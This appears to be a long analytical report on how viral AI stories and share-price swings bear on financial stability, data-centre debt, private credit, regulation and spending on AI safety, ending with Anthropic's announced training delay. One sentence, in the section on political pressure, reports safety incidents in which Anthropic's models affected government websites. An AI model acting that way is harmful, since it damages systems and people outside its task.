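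The Fed's figures are larger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed's 31% is higher than the earlier percentage mainly because the Fed counted more kinds of borrower and divided their debt by a smaller total that excludes banks.

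A fall in a company's share price does not force it to repay its bonds early. Most of the bonds that hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years, according to the BIS. Nervous lenders would demand higher yields on new bonds, but an extra half a percentage point on $305 billion would add only about $1.5 billion a year in interest, which is tiny compared with what these companies plan to spend on data centres. Smaller companies that constantly need new loans are at much greater risk. By 5 November investors were already demanding about 12.7% a year to insure CoreWeave's debt.

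Much of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts as debt. The BIS describes a common arrangement that it calls "shadow borrowing". A separate company, often owned by several investors, builds a data centre with some money from its owners and a lot of debt. The hyperscaler owns a minority share and signs a long lease, and the rent pays the interest. The lenders are mostly private credit funds and other large investors, while banks provide credit lines. The hyperscaler may also guarantee the building's value when the lease ends.

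Suppose such a company still owes $7 billion when the lease ends, and weak demand for AI has cut the data centre's value to $4 billion. Without a guarantee, the lenders lose $3 billion. If the hyperscaler has guaranteed a value of $6 billion, it pays $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. The guarantee moves most of the loss to a company that can probably afford it. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, the Fed made the same point about the whole network of leases and guarantees. The largest technology companies might absorb the losses in a downturn and so protect the rest of the system, but they have much more to lose than their reported debts suggest.

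The Fed put these obligations at more than $3 trillion for seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Bank of England's total for hyperscalers is over $4 trillion, but EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes ordinary debt. Both numbers sound more alarming than they are. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, added up the same kinds of obligation from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion:

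- $1.93 trillion was for purchase and supply contracts, including $707 billion of Alphabet's contracts for supplies, energy and content.
- $1.14 trillion was for leases that had not yet started.
- $115 billion, or about 4%, was for guarantees and similar support for other companies.

Most of the total is therefore the future cost of things the companies have chosen to buy, some of which have little to do with AI. The total also counts a dollar due in fifteen years the same as a dollar due today. If the rent on the new leases were due in equal amounts over fifteen years, the $1.14 trillion would be worth about $790 billion today at a 5% interest rate.

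The guarantees are small but growing quickly. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio, which nearly doubled the total. That maximum is more than Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia has to pay if certain tenants become insolvent or fail to pay. Those tenants would most likely get into trouble when demand for AI was weak, which is also when Nvidia would be selling fewer chips.

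High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of the data-centre debt, according to Lichtenberg. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, their financing vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. A 10% loss on all of it would be about $100 billion, less than 5% of the more than $2 trillion of capital in the US banking system. A loss that large is unlikely because much of the exposure is lending to very safe companies, but a few banks could hold far more than their share of the risky part.

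### Private credit and loans to software companies

Private credit is one possible channel because many of its borrowers are software companies, whose shares fell sharply in early 2026 on fears that AI would replace their products. BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) estimates that loans from private credit funds to subscription-software companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all the funds' direct loans to companies. About a third of private credit funds had lent to the sector.

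Private credit funds publish little, so the BIS studied business development companies (BDCs), listed funds that lend to mid-sized private firms and must report every quarter. BDCs account for about a fifth of direct loans in the US, and more than 15% of their lending in 2025 went to subscription-software companies. Between October 2025 and February 2026, software shares fell by almost 30% and BDC shares by about 10% on average. BDCs with many software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with few.

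A lender should lose less than a shareholder, because the borrower has to repay its loans before its owners get anything. If a software company is worth $100 and owes $40, its shares are worth $60. A 30% fall takes the shares to $42 and the company to $82, which is still about twice the debt. Lenders lose money only if the company's value falls by more than 60%, though that margin may be smaller for a company whose owners bought it at the high prices of 2021.

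Fears about software were probably not the only reason BDC shares fell. BDCs borrow too, so their share prices move by a larger percentage than the value of their loans. Suppose a BDC has $200 of loans, funded by $100 of borrowing and $100 from shareholders. If its shares fall by 10%, investors think the loans are worth $10 less. If $30 of the loans went to software companies and fear of AI explained the whole $10, investors would have written off a third of those loans, which seems far too pessimistic.

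The gap between the two groups of BDCs gives a better estimate. Suppose software made up 25% of the loans in one group and 5% in the other. For every $200 of loans, the first group had $40 more in software, and its shares lost $5 more, which implies that investors marked software loans down by about 12.5%. They might have done so if they expected an extra quarter of the borrowers to default and half of the money lent to them to be lost. On these assumptions, fear of what AI would do to software companies explains about $3.75 of the $10 average fall for a BDC with 15% of its loans in software, or a little over a third. The estimate depends heavily on the 25% and 5%, which are invented, and the BDCs that lend most to software may differ from the others in other ways.

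Other explanations for the rest of the fall are easy to find:

- The bankruptcies of the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor in September 2025 had made investors nervous about private lending.
- The Fed cut interest rates three times between September and December 2025, which reduced what BDCs earn, because most of their loans have floating rates.
- Investors were also withdrawing money. The BIS linked this pressure to the funds' efforts to attract ordinary savers.

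A 12.5% loss on $500 billion of software loans would be about $63 billion, less than 2% of the market value that Nasdaq companies lost in the week to 20 November 2026. Each dollar lost on the loans would do more damage, because the lenders have debts of their own, but the total is too small to cause a crisis unless lenders and investors panic about loans in general.

### Limits on withdrawals

Investors leave a listed BDC by selling their shares to someone else, so the fund keeps its money. Unlisted BDCs buy back shares from their investors, usually up to a limit, often 5% of the fund each quarter. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $800 million and the limit is $500 million, each gets 62.5% of what they asked for and has to wait for the rest. According to the Federal Reserve, concerns about the quality of the loans led to more requests in early 2026, and some funds enforced their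 limits.

The limits reduce the risk that a fund has to sell loans quickly at low prices, which would lower the value of similar loans elsewhere. But they may encourage investors to ask for their money early, or to ask for more than they want, because they expect to get only part of what they request. News of a limit can also frighten investors in other funds. Blue Owl's restrictions pushed down shares in other investment firms shortly before the Citrini essay came out.

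Fear of AI was probably one reason for the withdrawals, but it doesn't explain why they lasted so long. Software shares recovered between April and October 2026, yet in November 樊 reported that funds were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than arriving. If investors had been worried mainly about software companies, the recovery should have reassured them. Withdrawal requests may simply have taken a long time to clear, or savers may react more slowly than stock traders.

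Banks also lend to private credit funds. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that this lending had grown over the past decade but had limited information about it, according to Volkova (2026), in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*. In International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026), Fed officials acknowledged that their data may not capture how much banks could lose on loans to private credit funds that have financed AI companies and data centres.

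Stories can affect investors more here because investors lack information. Suppose ten funds have $100 of loans each, and one of them has lost $30. If investors know which one, they withdraw from that fund. If they don't, cautious investors may withdraw from all ten, although the average loss is only $3. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said that opaque financing can make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A viral essay about failing software loans could therefore do more damage here than in the stock market, even if it contained no new facts, because investors can't easily check it and have a reason to withdraw before others do. So far there is no sign that a particular story has caused such a run.

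### What the central banks conclude

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly asks a small group of people at banks, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks would do most harm to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. The share naming AI has risen quickly:

| Survey | People asked | Named AI | Main concerns about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 30% | A change in sentiment could cause large losses |
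| Spring 2026 | 20 | 50% | Share valuations, investment paid for with debt, weaker job market |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 87% | Cyberattacks, complex financing, a slowdown in AI profits |

The spring figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, and Schroeder described the autumn 2025 concerns for Reuters. So few people responded that the percentages represent about 7, 10 and 20 answers. The first increase could easily be chance, but an increase as large as the second would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

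The survey also measures more than fear of a fall in share prices. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that cyberattacks were a large part of the concern by the autumn of 2026. Cyberattacks have little to do with whether AI shares are overpriced. Respondents read the same news as everyone else, so stories about AI probably influenced their answers too. They answered in September and October 2026, before the US midterms and the worst of the sell-off.

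The Bank of England's latest assessment, published on 26 November after the sell-off, described repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn and called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It concluded that trouble in one area was becoming more likely to spread to another, but that spillovers had so far been limited and the UK financial system had been resilient.

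The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly argues that AI share prices depend on very ambitious profit forecasts, and that markets could fall if news about AI adoption disappoints. Euro-area banks have little direct exposure to AI, but they have close links with investment funds and other non-banks that do. The ECB also says an "optimistic narrative" about AI supported markets and growth in 2026 while energy costs were rising. If that is right, markets could suffer more if investors stopped believing this narrative than they have from any of the frightening essays.

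The Fed thinks the web of companies, lenders and financing vehicles behind the data centres needs close monitoring. It also compares the data-centre boom to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. The telecoms boom left many investors and some lenders with large losses, but the banking system survived it. Hyperscalers earn far more than most telecoms companies did, so until recently they needed less debt for a similar amount of building.

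None of the four institutions predicts a crisis, mainly because of bank capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Fed found in both of its 2026 reports that US banks' capital was close to record levels, and the ECB says that euro-area banks have large buffers too. But these assessments rely on banks' own reports, which Fed officials admit may miss some of the risk.

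### What authorities could do

Regulators have no tool for stopping a story from spreading, and giving them one would be a mistake, because a frightening story may be true. The law already forbids spreading lies to profit from a price move, but Citrini labelled its essay as a scenario. Regulators can still limit the damage when people believe a story.

*Trading halts.* US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The index's largest fall in the AI sell-offs of 2026 was 4.4%, on 5 November, so none of these limits applied. Halts would help most if computer programs were selling faster than people could think, because a pause would let people check what the programs were reacting to. According to Reuters, Barr warned that funds relying on AI models to trade could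 behave like a herd. Halts would help less if people were selling in response to an essay as long as Citrini's, which takes more time to assess.

*Liquidity rules.* Regulators can make banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a sudden outflow, and can stop funds from promising quick withdrawals when their loans take months to sell. These rules work regardless of which story frightens investors. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) reported that Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, said in November that Europe should rely more on non-bank finance but would need new rules to keep it safe. The silver crash suggests another rule, requiring investors who borrow to put up more cash while prices are calm, so that exchanges don't have to raise their demands during a crash.

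*Stress tests and capital.* In a stress test, regulators describe a severe recession and calculate whether each large bank would have enough capital left. If a bank's capital is 13% of its risk-adjusted assets and the losses would use up 6 percentage points, it would still have 7%, above the basic international minimum of 4.5%. Regulators could base a test on the Citrini scenario, with defaults on software loans, unemployment above 10% and falling house prices. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said on 16 November that staff had begun to model AI scenarios, from a boom to a disappointment, according to Lichtenberg. Stress tests cover banks much better than private credit funds, which hold more of the software loans.

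Regulators can also make banks build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in bad times. The Bank of England has kept this buffer at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). A bank with £500 billion of risk-adjusted assets therefore needs an extra £10 billion of capital.

*Disclosure* is the only one of these measures that could weaken a false story directly. If private credit funds had to publish their largest loans, and banks their lending to those funds, investors who read that software loans were failing could look up who had made them. They would withdraw only from the funds with losses. Cape Fear Advisors could break down the $3 trillion figure only because the seven companies publish their leases and guarantees. Disclosure would also make a true story spread faster, which might cause a weak fund to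 collapse sooner.

Disclosure would do much less to prevent swings in share prices. American Express and DoorDash already publish detailed accounts every quarter, and investors still sold their shares the day after the Citrini essay appeared.

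## Do these price swings distort spending on AI capability and AI safety?

Banks have come through the sell-offs so far, but swings in AI share prices could also do harm by changing what companies build. The argument has three steps:

1. Popular stories about AI move share prices.
2. Share prices affect how much money companies can raise and what their managers choose to build.
3. Popular stories therefore push money into the wrong projects, or keep it out of the right ones.

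The evidence that viral stories move share prices is mixed, because the stories that probably moved some shares usually arrived alongside real news. The argument that these swings distort spending also assumes that the new price is wrong. If investors sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they had learned something true about cheap AI, a company that then built fewer data centres would have spent its money better. A wrong price also has to last long enough to affect a decision. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, whereas the Nasdaq 100 recovered from the DeepSeek sell-off within days.

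### How share prices affect investment

Suppose a company is really worth $1 billion and has 100 million shares, so each is worth $10. It could spend $100 million on a project worth $110 million, but it has no spare cash and cannot borrow. If its shares trade at $10, it can fund the project by selling 10 million new ones, and each share will then be worth 1,110/110, or $10.09. If nervous investors will pay only $8, it has to sell 12.5 million, and each share will be worth 1,110/112.5, or $9.87. Managers who care about their existing shareholders will then turn down the project, even though it is worth more than it costs, because the shares are underpriced.

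Overpriced shares lead to wasteful building only if something else pushes managers to spend the money. At $12.50 the company has to sell only 8 million shares to raise $100 million, so its existing shareholders gain even if it spends the money on a project worth $90 million (1,090/108 = $10.09 a share). But they would gain more if the company left the $100 million in the bank (1,100/108 = $10.19 a share).

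In *When Does the Market Matter?*, Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003) tested whether share prices affect investment more at firms that need to sell shares. They ranked firms on an index that gives high scores to those with little cash, low profits and dividends, and heavy debts. Investment by the top fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the bottom fifth. Good prospects should raise both share prices and investment at any firm, but the gap between the two groups suggests that share prices also affect investment directly. It isn't proof, because share prices may be a better guide to the prospects of firms that are short of cash.

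Investors who reward spending can push managers to overspend. *Stock Market and Corporate Investment* examined periods when firms that invested unusually heavily had relatively high share prices. In those periods, firms that were already investing too much raised their investment further, and their shares later earned particularly low returns. An AI boom in which every new data centre raises the builder's share price could have the same result.

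Managers may also treat a share price as information. Prices combine what many traders know, so managers, lenders, regulators and customers can learn from them and act on what they learn. In *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, a review of research on this feedback, Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) argue that we should judge a price by how much it helps people make good decisions, as well as by how well it predicts profits. By that standard, a fall caused by a frightening essay is harmful if managers mistake it for news about their customers.

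It is unclear how much managers learn from share prices. *Strategic Information Revelation and Capital Allocation* studied listed US companies between 1990 and 2010. Managers who know little about their firm's prospects should rely most on its share price, but their investment was no more sensitive to the price than well-informed managers' investment was. The study concluded that firms learn from prices, but that this has a limited effect on their investment. A cloud company can see every day how much AI its customers use, so it probably has less to learn from its share price than most firms.

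### Data-centre plans after DeepSeek

If share prices strongly influenced the hyperscalers, the DeepSeek scare should have made them more cautious. Their own results announcements show the opposite:

| | Before the sell-off | Plan for 2025 just after it | Plan for 2025 in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $60–65 billion (plan for 2025) | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion |
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion (spent in 2024) | About $75 billion | $91–93 billion |
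| Amazon | $83 billion (spent in 2024) | About $100 billion | About $125 billion |

The companies could have planned even larger increases before the scare, but the scare clearly didn't reverse the trend. Meta is a weak test of this because its shares rose on the day Nvidia's crashed. Alphabet is a better test. Its shares fell about 7% the day after it announced the $75 billion plan, partly because investors thought the figure too high, but it later raised the plan twice.

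Rich companies can still come under pressure from investors, though. In late October 2022 Meta said its capital spending would be $34–39 billion in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. By February 2023 it had cut the plan to $30–33 billion. Meta said it had designed a cheaper kind of data centre, and its revenue had been shrinking, so the share price was at most one cause. Still, investors had complained for months about Meta's spending, and they may have contributed to the cut, which was badly timed because ChatGPT was just setting off the AI boom.

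It is too early to compare spending plans before and after the sell-off of November 2026. Hyperscalers usually update their plans with their quarterly results, which are next due in late January 2027. Bloomberg's report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects came out on 5 November, so Microsoft cannot have been responding to that day's fall. The companies have already signed contracts for much of what they will spend over the next few years, so any effect would show up first in new contracts, for data centres that open in 2028 or later.

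### Companies that spend more than they earn

A company whose business brings in more cash than it spends on data centres can ignore the stock market. One that brings in $50 billion a year and spends $80 billion has to find $30 billion elsewhere. If it raises that money by selling shares and their price falls by 30%, it has to sell 43% more of them. Lenders also watch the share price, because a company whose shares have collapsed will find it harder to raise the money to repay its loans.

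AI companies differ a lot in how exposed their spending is to these price swings. Oracle already spends more than its business brings in, and CoreWeave depends on nervous lenders. OpenAI is the most exposed, because its contract with Oracle will cost more per year on average than its current annual revenue, so it must raise money from investors who read the same viral stories.

Anthropic listed on 19 November, during the sell-off, and still raised its $81 billion. Its shares closed the first day 17% above the $83 offer price, although US indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*).

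At $83 a share, raising $81 billion takes about 976 million shares, or 7.4% of the company. It would have taken about 1.1 billion shares (8.2%) at the low and about 760 million (5.9%) at the 30 November price. A 44% price swing in about a week would have changed the cost of the sale by tens of billions of dollars, but probably not the decision to sell. A weaker company might have had to give up the sale, and Reuters reported in early November that smaller companies were struggling to raise money. Fear may therefore mainly shift funding from small AI companies to large ones. Researchers could test this by comparing how often small and large companies postponed or cancelled planned share sales.

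### Money for AI safety

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on safety. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and telling the public about them, but he gave no figure. The category is also vague, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably both improves safety and makes the product easier to sell.

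The best recent clue is that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work by the end of November and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If 150 people move and each costs $2 million a year, an invented figure, the total is $300 million. That is about 0.4% of Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (its current sales rate projected over a year), which was $81 billion at the end of October, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026). The computing power these people use might cost far more.

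A laboratory can neglect safety without pressure from the stock market. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so competition for computing power is a better explanation than share prices.

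A sell-off might make AI laboratories cut safety work first, because safety research brings in little revenue. But training the next model is one of a laboratory's largest costs, so a company that runs short of money may delay that instead, which would give safety researchers more time. If a laboratory that spends $20 billion on capability and $1 billion on safety cut both by a quarter, safety research would lose $250 million, but the models it has to keep up with might also improve more slowly. A sell-off could therefore make AI development safer or more dangerous. No study seems to have measured which, and doing so would require yearly figures for the staff and computing power devoted to capability and to safety, from several laboratories, in good and bad years for fundraising.

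Donors depend on share prices more directly. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (now Meta), and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022, when Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value, it gave $350 million to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned, partly because its assets had shrunk. Those grants weren't for AI, but they show that a fall in share prices can reduce giving within months. Funding from a few rich donors can also disappear altogether, as it did when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with a fund that had been paying for AI safety work.

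Anthropic's success may make safety funding even more dependent on AI shares. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though not necessarily to AI safety. Anthropic has about 13.2 billion shares, so 80% of a 1% stake was worth $7.8 billion at the late-November low and $11.2 billion on 30 November. That difference matters only if the owner sells on one of those days, and insiders usually can't sell until months after a listing. A foundation can also smooth out the swings by basing its yearly grants on the average value of its assets over three years. A 30% fall that reverses after a month would then lower the grants by less than 1%.

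Some donors might want this dependence. If AI advances faster than expected, AI shares will probably rise and safety research will be more urgent, so the money will arrive when it is most useful. The worst combination would be a long slump in AI shares while AI kept improving quickly, which could happen if competition between laboratories destroyed their profits. Donors who profit from AI may also be reluctant to pay for work that would slow it down. There seems to be no study of whether safety grants follow AI share prices. Many foundations publish their grants, so a study could start by matching the grant dates with the donors' shareholdings.

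### Do falling share prices discourage warnings?

Chip shares fell after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, so an executive who thinks AI is dangerous might now hesitate to say so. The people who run AI companies could lose a lot of money if their companies' shares fell. If Anthropic's shares were at $100, a 10% fall would reduce the company's value by $132 billion, and an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000.

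The September falls evidently did not silence Amodei, who published a longer list of proposals on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may outgrow human intelligence. But Anthropic had no listed shares in September, so the losses fell mostly on investors in other companies. The chip shares also recovered within weeks.

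Pressure from politicians is easier to document. Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that even officials who favour AI wished the companies' founders would stop talking about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". Curi also reported that Anthropic told US officials on Thursday 8 October about safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites, then published a blog post about them on Friday evening. Officials wondered whether the laboratories were managing damaging stories before their listings or were just bad at dealing with Washington. Anthropic said it briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

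We see only the warnings that people publish, so the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence that there is none. A better test would compare how many safety reports, incident disclosures and public warnings Anthropic and OpenAI publish before and after Anthropic's listing, while OpenAI remains private. If listing discourages companies from publishing bad news, Anthropic's count should fall relative to OpenAI's.

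### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics worry that AI executives warn too much about the technology's dangers. They accuse the laboratories of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies that have to follow them, often by making it costly for new competitors to enter. If the critics are right, frightening stories about AI would steer money towards the largest laboratories.

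David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, made this charge after Amodei's November essay, which proposed risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen quote him as calling these measures "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If the rules cost $20 million per model, that would be 0.025% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $100 million.

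Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model. Leading models use roughly 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ by an outside estimate and cost $5.6 million, so a training run of less than $20 million could cross the threshold. This supports Sacks's objection, but he was mainly worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. Most of those are adapted from existing models, which takes far less computing. Whether the rules would cover them depends on whether the computing used to train the original model counts toward the threshold.

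Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. A threshold high enough to exempt every start-up might therefore leave out some dangerous models.

Critics who favour regulation share Sacks's suspicion of the companies' motives but disagree with him about the remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to list its shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Noah similarly argued that rules are necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't write them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wanted the laboratories to slow down without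 asking for anything in return, and preferred to discipline them through liability for harm rather than a system of government approval.

An executive can benefit from a rule and still be right that it is needed. If investors believe the charge, a credible call for regulation should raise the shares of the leading laboratories and lower those of smaller developers. The price moves in September were ambiguous. SoftBank fell despite its stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI had just ruled out a 2026 listing. Alphabet rose, but so did other big buyers of chips. A proper test would follow the shares of large and small AI developers around each step of an actual bill, but Congress has not passed one.

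### Anthropic's training delay as a test

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was the first time a listed AI laboratory had said it would hold back its own work for safety. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

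The shares rose, though they should have fallen if investors punished caution. Nolan reported that they were up about 7% at the opening, and they closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

The rise in the share price doesn't show that investors rewarded the delay. The shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day. On the Monday, 金融界 reported rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and one analyst expected recurring revenue to have grown about 10% in the month. For a company valued at $1.3 trillion, that is probably bigger news than a six-week delay. The Nasdaq Composite also rose 1.45%. The shares reached a record later in the week, when investors also expected the company to join the Nasdaq 100, which forces funds that track the index to buy (*IPO-Absturz vergessen*, 2026).

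An event study can't separate these causes, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, too few to show what is normal for them. If their beta is 2 and their daily standard deviation is 9%, which is plausible for a share that had recently fallen 9% and risen 11% in single days, the S&P 500's rise of 0.64% accounts for 1.3 points of the move. That leaves an abnormal return of about 14.6%, with a t-statistic of 1.6. A move that large would happen by chance on about one day in nine.

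Chip shares also rose that day, but they had fallen sharply after the September essay. The simplest explanation is that a six-week delay to one company's training run hardly changes how many chips the world will buy. Anthropic can use the spare computing power to serve customers, and it probably has to pay for most of it anyway. Investors may also have stopped being surprised by these announcements. Either way, the delay is no evidence of how share prices would respond to a long pause by several laboratories.

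Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after raising $81 billion, when it had less need to please investors than at almost any other time. This fits Baker, Stein and Wurgler's finding, because a company with plenty of cash can act without worrying much about its share price. The same announcement a month earlier might have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in its share sale, and OpenAI, which still has to raise money, would take a larger risk by doing the same. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the timing was deliberate.

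Anthropic's decision in January could be a better test. If the company extends the delay on a day without other news about its revenue, minute-by-minute share prices for Anthropic, its suppliers and its competitors would show much more clearly what investors think a safety delay costs.
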